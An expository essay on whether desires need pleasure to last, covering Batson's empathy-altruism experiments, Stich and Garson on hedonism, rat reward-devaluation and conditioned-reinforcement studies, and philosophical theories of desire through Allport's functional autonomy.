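The philosopher Stephen Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, dismisses several of the reasons that Sober and Wilson give for the claim about reliability. They argue that a hedonistic parent might sometimes fail to feel distress, or might feel too little to outweigh the pleasure of, say, chocolate ice cream. Stich answers that fear could fail in the same ways. The sight of a tiger has to produce fear, and much more of it than the prospect of a stubbed toe, yet people evolved to avoid tigers through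 fear rather than through an intrinsic desire to get away from them. Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both kinds of motive has a backup if one fails. Stich replies that backups have drawbacks and that evolution has often produced none, even for organs as important as the heart and liver.

He takes an argument about learning much more seriously. A hedonistic mother gets up for her crying baby because she believes that helping will make her feel better. If she does this night after night and never feels better, she might think she chose the wrong remedy, such as feeding a baby who was cold. But if she keeps finding the right remedy and still feels no better, she ought to drop the belief, and she will then lose her desire to help. A mother with an intrinsic desire for the baby's welfare doesn't need that belief to want to help. Sober and Wilson are in effect applying the removal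 test to both mothers and predicting that only the altruist will still want to help.

Stich replies that the hedonist could pass as well. Some mental representations, which he calls sub-doxastic states, work like beliefs in reasoning but hardly respond to evidence, and people usually cannot detect them by introspection. The rules of grammar are an example, on Noam Chomsky's account of language. A speaker can hold a completely mistaken theory of her own grammar without speaking any differently. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke likewise propose that children have innate assumptions about physical objects, which still affect how people do in experiments after they have learned better. If the mother's assumption that helping will relieve her is of this kind, no number of bad nights will remove it. She will keep helping, but her desire to help will still be instrumental, because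 she wants to help only as a means to feeling better.

If such parents are possible, the removal test has a further weakness, even with the three checks described earlier. Stich's mother could notice that the reward has stopped, get nothing in its place, and have enough time for unlearning, yet still want only relief for its own sake.

Garson thinks that Stich has narrowed the gap in reliability without closing it. The hedonistic design still has an extra part, a mutation could stop that part from developing, and over enough generations even a small difference in fitness can matter. That seems right, but the remaining advantage is much smaller than the one Sober and Wilson began with, and selection does not always produce the better design, so their argument gives a modest reason to expect intrinsic desires for a child's welfare.

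### Batson's experiments on helping

The social psychologist Daniel Batson looked for such desires in the laboratory. From the early 1980s he and his colleagues tested the hypothesis that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person for whom one feels it. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, call this the empathy-altruism hypothesis. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need, and distinguishes it from personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety.

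People who feel empathy help more, but a hedonist can say they do so to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer. Batson saw that leaving would also end this discomfort. If people with high empathy want only relief, many of them should leave when leaving is easy. Leaving would not achieve their aim if they want the other person to be better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the best-known of these experiments, which Batson and his colleagues published in 1981. Students watched a scripted recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was plainly suffering, and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.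 Some students knew they could leave if they refused, while others knew they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters had earlier shown each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to her own or very different.

These are the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Must watch eight more trials |
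|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most students with low empathy left when they could, as the hedonist predicts. Most of those with high empathy helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only eleven students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person, but the difference between 18% and 91% is hard to attribute to chance. Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments with a different way of making escape easy and a different person in need.

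The pattern did not hold in one case, when the experimenters said that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. Batson had expected this, since a person can want to help Elaine for her own sake but want even more to avoid pain. The result also shows that the method can detect self-interest in people with high empathy, so it is more informative that the other experiments did not detect it.

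However, leaving the room may not be enough to escape distress. Someone who walked out on her own mother would not expect to feel better in the corridor, and students who felt strongly for Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her. If so, a desire for relief would lead them to help in both conditions. The same goes for guilt, which people would also still feel after leaving. In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this by varying how easily people thought they could stop thinking about the person in need. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected this to be comparatively easy. That is evidence against the view that people help as a conscious plan to avoid distressing thoughts, and against most versions of the guilt explanation, since guilt about someone requires thinking about her. It is not evidence against an assumption like that of Stich's mother, which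 nothing an experimenter said could change. But if no prospect of relief can redirect a desire for relief, that desire behaves so much like a desire to help that the hedonist would need separate evidence that it is a desire for relief.

A slightly different explanation, mood repair, is that empathy makes people sad and they help in order to cheer themselves up. In an experiment reported in 1990, John Dovidio and his colleagues induced empathy for a young woman by asking participants to take her perspective on one of two different problems she faced. Empathy made participants more willing to help with that problem, but not with the other. If they had simply wanted to feel better by doing a good deed, empathy should have made them more willing to help with either problem. A hedonist could reply that sadness about a particular problem lifts only when someone solves that problem, but this is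 again the view that people help to relieve their own distress, and it has to answer the evidence from the escape experiments. EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* credits Batson's research with showing that the motive empathy produces is distinct from the desire to relieve a bad mood.

Batson and his colleagues also tested whether people help because they fear what others will think of them. Students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student, and then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. The experimenters used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires for the others, and promised them that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. In both groups, students with high empathy offered her more time than those with low empathy.

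Robert Cialdini and his colleagues raised a more radical objection in 1997. They proposed that people who feel for someone come to see that person as partly themselves, so that helping her is a way of helping themselves. Participants showed how close they felt to the person in need by choosing from pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, and rated the extent to which they would use "we" to describe the two of them. In three studies, this sense of oneness, not empathy, appeared to lead people to help. Batson's group criticised the methods, ran two experiments that avoided the problems, and found a clear effect of empathy.

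Even if Cialdini's results had held up, they would not have supported hedonism. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is being self-interested because she will be the same person at seventy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a student who picks two overlapping circles to represent herself and Elaine does not believe that they are one person. She may think that they are alike or close, and people can want something for the sake of someone they feel close to.

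Most of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many results from studies of that size. In 2018 William McAuliffe and his colleagues ran a preregistered study, committing to their methods in advance, with 680 people online. They called their findings "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping. This makes the effect that Batson set out to explain more credible, but the case for his explanation still depends mainly on the older, smaller experiments.

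Batson tested six egoistic explanations, found that none fitted the evidence, and tentatively accepted that empathy produces altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his list was incomplete. A student who believed that God punishes people for ignoring those they pity would help Janet for selfish reasons, even if a sealed envelope kept the help secret from other people. Nobody has tested this explanation systematically. Stich, who co-wrote the entry, had already written in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013) that it is far from clear that altruism exists. Others think psychologists should now accept that it does, including the researcher Brown, whose work the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Evidence of Altruism in Turbulent Times* describes.

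Some of the gaps in Batson's case for altruism do not support hedonism. The students might have wanted to do their duty, or to follow a norm about helping people in trouble. Batson would then be wrong that they wanted Elaine to be better off for her own sake. But if they wanted to do their duty for its own sake, they had an intrinsic desire for something other than pleasure, and hedonism would still be false. Refuting hedonism takes much less evidence than proving altruism, and on the present evidence hedonism is probably false.

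Some people may also help without any intrinsic desire to do so. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of about eighteen months will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and nobody offers them anything for it. The children may want to help, but they may also have been praised or smiled at for similar things before. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argue that earlier rewards can make helping habitual, so that people keep doing it even when they can no longer expect a reward. A child who helped out of habit would be pursuing neither pleasure nor the adult's welfare.

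## Whether a desire needs pleasure to last

If psychological hedonism is false, people want some things other than pleasure for their own sake. Pleasure could still determine how long those desires last. A woman who volunteers at a night shelter may care about the people who sleep there without thinking of her own enjoyment, yet stop caring within a year or two if the work never feels good.

Garson allows for this by separating what a desire is for, its content, from what sustains it. Psychological hedonism is a theory of the content of desires, and reinforcement hedonism is a theory of what sustains them. Garson compares a person's intrinsic desires to a population under natural selection, in which some are innate, others are acquired, and those with no link to pleasure die out. Instrumental desires do not need pleasure in this way. The volunteer's desire to catch a certain bus lasts as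 long as she believes it will take her to the shelter.

Garson offers the view as a compromise between Butler and Bentham. On this view, Butler was right that people want food or revenge and not just the pleasure of getting it, and Bentham was right that pain and pleasure, which he called mankind's "two sovereign masters", govern every desire.

Reinforcement hedonism therefore predicts that a desire that no longer brings pleasure will soon disappear, whatever the person believes about it. Mill predicts that some of these desires will last, because a person with a confirmed character keeps pursuing her purposes after they stop pleasing her. The two views make different predictions about what the volunteer will do in her second or third joyless year.

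### Pleasure in imagining

This prediction is harder to test because Garson also counts the pleasure of imagining a desire satisfied. That pleasure explains how someone can want what he does not expect to enjoy. A man may love to picture his revenge while knowing that taking it would probably be unpleasant.

Most people who want something enjoy picturing it, so a defender of the view that desires need pleasure to last can nearly always find a pleasure to point to. A volunteer at a homeless shelter may get no pleasure from her shifts and still like to imagine a city where nobody sleeps outside.

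The view can still be tested, but a removal test must also take away the pleasure of imagining the goal achieved. Depression sometimes does this. In 1826 Mill imagined all his reforms achieved and felt no joy, and by his own account he no longer desired them, as reinforcement hedonism predicts. If someone felt no such joy for years and still found new ways to promote the reforms, that would be strong evidence against reinforcement hedonism. Garson would also have to define "soon", because without a rate of decline, a defender can answer every case of persistence by saying that the desire needs more time to fade.

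It is also hard to tell whether the pleasure sustains the desire or results from it. The volunteer may enjoy picturing the city because she wants it to exist. The pleasure would then last as long as the desire, whether or not it helped to sustain the desire. Garson accepts that a related finding would refute his reinforcement hedonism, namely that a single brain signal causes both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire, while the pleasure itself strengthens nothing. He thinks the evidence has not settled this.

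Garson argues that reinforcement hedonism is not true by definition, as it would be if "pleasure" just meant whatever strengthens desires. Some researchers think drugs can strengthen wanting by a route that bypasses pleasure, and this idea makes sense even if they are wrong. Garson admits that he has no precise definition of pleasure and expects neuroscience to supply one.

Garson finds it harder to say why pleasure should be the only thing that maintains intrinsic desires. Few people would deny that it maintains some of them, but he concedes that he cannot rule out a second mechanism. Sober and Wilson's argument about parents doesn't settle the question either. They could assume that altruistic and hedonistic parents would need brains that use equal resources, because the two differ only in what they want. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ over which mechanism maintains desires,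 and nobody knows which mechanism would use fewer resources.

### Rats that had to taste the reward

Garson's main evidence comes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who proposed that two systems control an animal's behaviour. One represents goals and the actions that lead to them. The other consists of reflexes, conditioned associations and habits, and responds to the body's needs. A rat can know that a lever brings sugar without knowing whether sugar is good for it in its present state. On Dickinson's hedonic interface theory, feelings connect the two systems. When the rat tastes the sugar, its body reacts, the rat feels the reaction as pleasant or unpleasant, and that feeling determines how much the rat values sugar as a goal from then on.

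If Dickinson is right, a rat that would now find a drink disgusting should keep working for it until it tastes the drink again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes experiments in which Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tested this. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, either straight away or after a delay long enough to keep the illness from putting them off the sugar. Later, some of the rats drank the sugar solution again before a test in which the lever delivered nothing. Among the rats injected straight away, only those that had tasted the sugar again pressed less. If one bout of illness had taught the rats that sugar was a sign of sickness to come, all the rats injected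 straight away should have pressed less.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) summarises a 1992 experiment in which Balleine found the same pattern with hunger. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Half of them had eaten the pellets before training, when they were not hungry. After training, he let some rats in each half eat freely and kept the others hungry, then gave them all the lever without any pellets. Full rats pressed as much as hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry, in which case they pressed less but did not stop. *Animal emotion* reports that the pattern also held in reverse: rats trained when they were not hungry pressed no more once they were hungry, unless they had already tried the food while hungry.

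Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment with thirst, using sweetened or starchy drinks and eight rats in each group. These are the numbers of presses in the test, as a percentage of those in the last training session:

| | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Had first tried the drink when thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Had first tried the drink when not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

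The 40% group pressed reliably less than the other three groups, and the differences among those three could easily be due to chance. In a further experiment, 36 rats learned to pull a chain for one drink and press a lever for another. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had previously tried while not thirsty. So they had learned something about that particular drink, and were not just sluggish from having had enough water.

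*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reports that researchers have since found the same need for direct experience when they change the value of warmth, sex, or rewards that depend on a drug state.

Robert Rescorla obtained a different result in the 1990s. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one food had been followed by illness, they cut back on the action that had earned it, without tasting that food again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differed because of how close the action was to the reward. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach the food, and illness reduced the pushing at once even when it left the pressing unchanged. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so the lever or chain was the last step before the food.

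In one experiment, thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to get sugar solution. Illness immediately reduced the second action but not the first. In another group of rats, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and made no further difference to the second. Signals of food or drink seem to affect the last step directly, without a fresh experience of the reward. Something similar may explain why salt-deprived rats went straight to a stick that had previously come with a spray of salt water. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts this finding with the tasting experiments.

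The rat experiments support reinforcement hedonism because it took a new experience of the reward, not just a change in the body, to alter how hard the rats worked for it from a distance. But the experimenters counted lever presses and inferred the feelings. A psychological hedonist could also say that the rats wanted pleasure all along and learned from tasting the sugar that it no longer provided any. Garson accepts this and rejects psychological hedonism on separate grounds.

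The experiments also suggest that a goal can last for a time without pleasure to maintain it. Rats that had not tasted the reward in their new state kept working at the old rate, as if the goal's value stayed the same until new experience changed it. A person who never gets what she wants might keep wanting it for the same reason, whether or not she enjoys imagining it. If so, Garson may not need pleasure in imagination to explain a lifelong desire for world peace, but he would have to give up the claim that every lasting desire depends on some pleasure.

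Mill's prediction is about people who have experienced an act many times since it stopped pleasing them. The rats that had tasted the reward in their new state are the closer comparison, and they worked less. This is some evidence against Mill, but only for food and drink in a half-hour test.

### What a desire consists in

Whether the volunteer can have a desire without pleasure also depends on what a desire is. On the action-based definition, she desires to help the people at the shelter as long as she is disposed to do what she believes will help them. This definition does not include pleasure, so only observation can show whether her desire will outlast the pleasure.

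Critics say that this definition counts too many things as desires. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and who then gets so nervous that he serves that way. So he is disposed to double-fault, though he does not want to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some action theorists reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that a belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them.

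This reply does not obviously deal with Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees for no reason. Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that an intrinsic desire always gives a person some reason to act on it, so Radioman, who has no reason to turn on radios, has no desire to. An action theorist can deny that intrinsic desires always give reasons, as several prominent philosophers do. People who go back a fourth time to check a locked door may well want to check it, even if they have no good reason to.

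Smithies instead defines desire by pleasure. One objection is that mildly depressed people seem to lose more of their pleasure than of their desires, a point Timothy Schroeder made in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. For example, a depressed volunteer may enjoy nothing and still want the shelter to stay open. Smithies replies that depression can block a disposition without removing it. In his example, Barbara asks a bartender to leave a match on although she is too depressed to enjoy it. She would normally be pleased when the bartender agreed, and on this view she still has that disposition.

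While the depression lasts, it is hard to tell a blocked disposition from a lost one, and Smithies admits that philosophers have trouble explaining the difference in more basic terms. Barbara's recovery would provide some evidence. She had probably kept the disposition if she enjoyed the first match she saw after she got better, and probably lost it if she had to learn to like the sport again.

Smithies rejects the simple pleasure theory, according to which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when one seems to have it. His counterexample is Charlotte, who wants to see a rare sport again only while she is unsure whether she ever will. She would lose interest if she learned either that she would see it or that she would not, so she would never be pleased to think her desire satisfied. But she enjoys imagining the match. Smithies therefore proposes that to desire something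 is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence. Peter Carruthers reaches a similar view in *Explaining our Actions* (2025), arguing that to want something is to represent it as pleasant.

Garson holds that pleasure in imagining what is desired helps to cause the desire to last, whereas Smithies holds that the disposition to feel that pleasure is the desire. On Smithies's view, Mill's prediction is false by definition, because nobody can keep a desire after losing the disposition. Smithies applies this view to Fred Feldman's example of a man who does his duty for its own sake and takes no pleasure even in the thought of it. In his view, the man does not desire to do his duty and acts only because he believes it is right. Mill gave almost the same answer in *Utilitarianism* when he classed the hero's persistence as will rather than desire.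 This answers the objection but leaves open how long the man will go on doing his duty, which observation could settle.

Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, whose theory Pober sets out in detail, define desire without reference to action or pleasure. They start from a learning system in the brain that compares the reward an animal expects with what it receives, and uses the difference to adjust what the animal expects and does in future. Their example is Juan, a beginner who steps back at the right moment in a dance and sees his partner smile. If the smile makes his brain more likely to produce that step next time, it was a reward. On their theory, to desire something intrinsically is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward in this sense. Juan still has the desire when he is asleep.

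Schroeder thinks pleasure is a normal effect of this system, not part of the desire. The volunteer could therefore stop enjoying her work and keep her desire, provided that her brain still learned from the good she did. The theory also implies that a creature unable to act or feel could have desires, which sounds absurd to many people. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, so science has to discover what it is, and it could turn out to lack the features by which people usually recognise it.

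Pober accepts that desires are states of the brain's reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frogs' legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Their theory implies that she desired frogs' legs all along, and that Homer, who found his Milky Way too sweet, had not desired one since childhood. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that Marge had always desired food that tastes like chicken but did not know that frogs' legs do. Pober therefore relies more on the argument that a desire has to move people before they get what they want, whereas the brain registers a reward only after they receive it. He concludes that a desire for something is the system's prediction that it will be rewarding.

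Arpaly and Schroeder had already objected that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can represent the same thing but call for different responses. Suppose someone both expects and wants sunshine in Boston tomorrow. If she wakes to grey skies, she should give up the expectation. But if she owned a machine that controlled the weather, her desire would be a reason to switch it on.

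Little of this disagreement is about behaviour. Both accounts are consistent with the lever pressing of Balleine's full rats, which had never eaten the pellets on a full stomach. Pober can say that the rats still wanted the pellets because their brains had not yet revised the prediction. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that the rats wanted the pellets less but worked for them because of an outdated prediction. Pober's description is closer to ordinary speech.

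A theory of what desire is can be combined with different theories of what maintains it. For example, someone who accepts the action-based definition could agree with either Garson or Mill about how long the volunteer's desire will last.

| View | What happens to a desire when its pleasure stops |
|---|---|
| Psychological hedonism | Unless it was a desire for pleasure itself, it was instrumental, and it ends when the person no longer believes that its object will bring pleasure or relief. |
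| Reinforcement hedonism (Garson) | It fades, whatever the person believes, unless she still enjoys imagining it satisfied. |
| Hedonic interface theory (Dickinson) | It keeps its old strength until she next experiences its object, and then weakens. |
| Mill's account of purpose | She may persist indefinitely, though Mill later called this will and not desire. |
| Action-based theory | It lasts as long as she is disposed to act for its object. The definition does not settle how long that will be. |
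| Simple pleasure theory | It ends if she has lost the disposition to be pleased, but not if something is only blocking it. |
| Imagined-pleasure theory (Smithies) | It survives disappointment with the thing itself, but ends if she loses the disposition to enjoy imagining it. |
| Reward theory (Arpaly and Schroeder) | It lasts as long as her brain treats its object as a reward, with or without pleasure. |
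| Revised reward theory (Pober) | It lasts until her brain stops predicting reward, which may take many disappointments and in addiction may never happen. |

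## How a means becomes an end through learning

Hartley thought that children come to love money because it keeps arriving together with treats and attention. Psychologists have since produced something similar in rats, using lights and tones. A light that means nothing to a rat at first can become something the rat will work for, called a conditioned reinforcer. Experimenters can then run a form of the removal test by spoiling the reward that used to come with the light and seeing whether the rat still works for the light.

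In the first stage of the standard experiment, a light comes on and food follows, whatever the rat does. After enough repetitions, the rat salivates or goes to the food cup as soon as it sees the light. The experimenter then gives the rat a lever it has never pressed before. Pressing the lever briefly turns on the light but brings no food, yet rats press it again and again. Since no press has ever produced food, food cannot have strengthened the pressing directly, so the light must have done so.

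That does not show that the rat wants the light for its own sake. As Rigoli (2026) points out in *On the origin of the reward function*, the rat may press because it expects food to follow the light, as food always has.

Rigoli starts from a common model of decisions, in which an agent combines beliefs about what leads to what with a "reward function" that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Someone who opens the fridge to get a chocolate bar might give the chocolate 10 and the fridge zero. The chocolate is an end because it has a positive number of its own, while the fridge is only a means. The experimenter needs to know whether the rat still gives the light a zero.

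### Spoiling the food

In 2005 Parkinson and colleagues tested this by pairing a cue with sugar water, then using lithium chloride to put the rats off the sugar water before they saw the lever. The rats still learned to press the lever for the cue, which they should not have done if they wanted it only as a sign of sugar water. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

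In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007), Burke, Franz and colleagues describe a similar experiment with 11 rats. Each rat learned that a 30-second cue led to three flavoured sugar pellets and that a control cue did not. The experimenters then repeatedly gave some of the rats the pellets, followed by an injection that made them ill, until they refused the pellets. The other rats had the same injections, but on different days from the pellets. Finally, the experimenters gave every rat a lever and a chain. Using one of these turned on the food cue for a second, on average every other time, and using the other turned on the control cue.

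Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue than for the control cue, a difference that would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The experimenters found no sign that the rats that refused the pellets worked less for the cue than the others. With so few animals, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but they found none in a second set of 12 rats either.

The result also avoids a problem with some experiments on Dickinson's theory, where rats kept working for a food because they had not tasted it since it lost its value. Burke's rats had tasted the pellets again after their first illness, and by the end they would not eat them.

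Burke and colleagues also created a cue that rats wanted only as a means. They taught five rats that one light meant, for example, banana pellets and another meant grape, two flavours the rats liked equally. Then they presented the grape light together with a new tone, and delivered banana. Because the rats already expected something just as good from the grape light, the tone could teach them only the flavour. The rats later worked for this tone about as hard as for the banana light. In a follow-up experiment, rats stopped working for such a tone altogether once its flavour had lost its value. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also stopped rats working for the tone but not for an ordinary food cue. So rats can have at least two reasons to work for a cue, and experimenters can remove one and leave the other.

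The other reason is less clear. Burke and colleagues suggest that an ordinary food cue triggers a general good feeling that does not depend on any particular food. If they are right, a psychological hedonist can say that the rat presses for the feeling and that the light is again a means. The light might also make the rat expect something good but unspecified, since a rat that became ill after eating banana pellets still likes other food. Rigoli's conclusion is therefore a little too strong. The rats' interest in the cue no longer depended on the food that had produced it, but it may still have depended on pleasure. This resembles the middle stage of Mill's account, in which the drinker has come to enjoy the glass of wine itself, rather than the last stage, in which he keeps drinking without enjoying anything about it.

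### Cues further from the food

Rescorla taught animals that a light led to food. Then, with no food present, he taught them that a tone led to the light, and they began to respond to the tone as well. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. According to Rigoli's summary, when the food later lost its value because the animals were full or it had made them ill, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

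If the tone had worked by reminding the animals of the light, and the light by reminding them of food, spoiling the food should have weakened the response to both. Rizley and Rescorla found something similar with fear. They taught rats that one signal meant a shock was coming and that a second signal meant the first was coming. They then presented the first signal without shocks until the rats no longer feared it, but the rats still feared the second.

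A common explanation is that the animal stores a value for the tone, called a cached value, with no record of where it came from. The rat also has a cached value for the light, but it knows that food follows the light and can use that knowledge when the food goes bad. It has no such knowledge about the tone, because food never followed it. Similarly, a man who as a boy loved his grandmother's house for her cakes, and came to love the bus that went there, may still be fond of the bus long after he has stopped liking cake.

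These results are about responses like salivating, not working for something. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals will press a lever for the second cue after the food has lost its value. The experiments are also in tension, because Rescorla's animals stopped responding to the light, while Parkinson's rats still worked for theirs. Rigoli infers that the nearer cue is partly a means and partly an end, and the further one is wholly an end. That may be right, but salivating and lever pressing differ enough that the comparison needs to be made within one experiment.

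### How quickly a cue loses its value

A cue that keeps its value when the food is spoiled can still lose it when food stops coming. In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for how a cue gains and loses value. In its simple form, it is the rule by which the pianist's expectation faded in the earlier example, with the value of the cue moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the actual reward on each trial. (In full, the rule subtracts the values of all the cues present, so an animal learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward.)

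The rule cannot explain second-order conditioning, since no reward ever follows the tone. Later models solve this by counting the value of the light as if it were a reward. With that change, a learning rate of 0.1 and no discount for delay, a light that starts at 1 and a tone that starts at 0 have these values when the tone repeatedly leads to the light and no food ever comes:

| Pairings of tone and light | Value of the light | Value of the tone |
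|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

By the tenth pairing, the tone has a higher value than the light it acquired that value from. But the tone's value has already peaked, and from then on both values fall towards zero. In this model, an acquired end can outlast the means that produced it, but not by much.

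Rigoli reports that real animals stop working for a cue if they keep getting it without food. So an acquired end can survive a fall in the value of the original reward but still fade when that reward never follows it.

### Why the response comes back

On the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the animal has lost most of what it learned about a cue whose value has fallen to 0.12. But extinguished responses return easily, which is hard to reconcile with such a loss. They often return after only a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. They also return when the animal meets the cue outside the place where extinction happened. Rigoli calls this reinstatement, but it is usually called renewal, as in the title of a 2011 paper by Mark Bouton and his colleagues on lever pressing and similar behaviour. Reinstatement usually means that the response returns after the animal receives the original reward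 or punishment again.

*Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* reports that mice of a common laboratory strain took about twelve sessions to learn a response for food and about eight extinction sessions, in which they got no food, to stop. When the experimenters then brought back the cues that had accompanied the food, sometimes with a little food and sometimes without, the mice made seven to ten more responses, out of a possible thirty, than in the last extinction session.

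Bouton's explanation is that the animal keeps the first lesson through extinction and learns a second one, that the cue does not bring food here and now. The second lesson is tied more closely than the first to where and when the animal learned it, so when the surroundings change, the animal acts on the first lesson again. Spontaneous recovery fits this explanation if a later date counts as a change of surroundings. A woman who stopped checking her work email during six months' leave might find herself doing it again on her first morning back at her desk.

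This means that an observer using the removal test may wrongly conclude that a desire has gone after watching it fade in only one place, just as one who stops watching too early may mistake slow unlearning for a lasting desire. Rigoli adds that nobody has established whether acquired ends recover in these ways, since most of the evidence comes from responses to cues, not from animals working to obtain them.

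### Why intermittent reward slows extinction

Animals usually persist longer after a reward stops if they had received it only some of the time than if they had received it every time. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the opposite. If food follows a light on half the trials, the value of the light settles at around 0.5, and ten trials without food should then reduce it to about 0.17, half of what would remain if food had always followed the light.

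One explanation is that after intermittent reward, an animal takes longer to notice that anything has changed. If food has followed every press, the first failure is evidence of a change. If food has followed half of them, about one run of five presses in 32 will all fail by chance. If it has followed one press in ten, even ten failures in a row have a probability of about 35%. Intermittent reward may also teach persistence directly, because an animal that carries on after a failure eventually gets food for doing so.

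The effect has exceptions. Rats avoid a taste that has been followed by illness, but Dwyer, Gasalla Canto and Lopez (2019), in *Partial reinforcement and conditioned taste aversion*, found no evidence that they go on avoiding it for longer when illness followed it only some of the time rather than every time.

Most of the rewards people get from one another are intermittent. If parents praise a child for tidying her room on some days and not on others, she may go on tidying long after they have stopped praising her altogether. She may do so because she has not yet noticed that the praise has stopped, rather than because she has come to value a tidy room.

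### Allport's sailor

The best-known case in Allport's 1937 paper is a former sailor. Allport supposes that the man first came to love the sea because he earned his living from it, so that it was, in laboratory terms, a conditioned stimulus associated with food. The man is now a rich banker and no longer needs to go to sea to earn a living, but he longs for it as much as ever, and perhaps more. Allport calls such a motive functionally autonomous.

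One objection is that conditioned reinforcers lose their effect when the reward no longer follows them. If the sea was a conditioned reinforcer for the sailor, as the light was for the rat, his longing for it should have faded once he stopped making his living from it. If it has not faded, he must still be getting something from the sea, and his motive depends on that.

A defender of Allport has several replies. The banker never goes to sea, so he has no chance to learn that doing so is no longer rewarded. His wages as a sailor may have been irregular, which would make the longing slower to fade. The longing may have faded ashore and returned when he smelled a harbour. Or what he loves may be several steps away from food, like Rescorla's tone, so that its value no longer depends on whether he is hungry. All four are good reasons to expect the longing to last for years, but the first three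 explain only why he has not yet unlearned it, and even the tone eventually loses its value if nothing replenishes it.

The longing could last indefinitely with no other reward only if the learning rule counted the value of being at sea as a reward. The reward would then always equal the value, so the difference between them would be zero and the value would never change. Rigoli proposes something close to this, with the cached value of a cue entering the reward function and guiding decisions as any other reward would. But rats eventually stop pressing for a light, so the light's value cannot be sustaining itself in this way.

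Unlike a light, sailing is enjoyable for other reasons, such as the skill it takes and the company. Suppose these are worth 0.6 to the banker. When the wages stop, the value of sailing falls from 1 towards 0.6 and levels off. His motive no longer depends on the wages, as Allport said, and an observer who knew only about the wages would think it depended on no reward. The same is probably true of Allport's musician. The research on conditioned reinforcement therefore supports Allport's claim that a motive can become independent of its origin, but gives little support to the stronger claim that it can become independent of every reward.

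### Money, tradition and generosity

Rigoli suggests that animals form acquired ends, such as a light that is no use in itself to a hungry rat, because doing so saves effort. No brain can work out whether each possible act will eventually lead to food or safety. If money leads to good things nearly everywhere, it is easier to treat money as good and stop there. Gay made much the same point in 1731, when he called such principles "resting places". But this shortcut saves effort by skipping the check on whether the good things are still coming, so it will go wrong when circumstances change, as they have for the miser.

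The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that money, praise and high marks at school are especially powerful because people have experienced them together with many different rewards. Experiments have given this idea only modest support. Rigoli has proposed instead that a thing's power depends on the number of situations in which it has led to reward, so money should mean more to someone who has spent it in many markets than to someone who has spent it in only one. Nobody has tested this systematically.

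People may also learn ends from one another without any pairing with reward. Greer and Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer, and the discs did not affect their performance. After watching other children receive discs, the children did better at a task when it earned them discs. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning, and considers this and similar studies the best evidence for it. The children had never exchanged a disc for anything, so they had no experience of it as a means. But a four-year-old who sees an adult handing out discs may reasonably suppose that they are useful for something, or that getting one means the adult is pleased. Spoiling those other possible rewards, as Parkinson spoiled the sugar, would help to show whether the children wanted the discs themselves.

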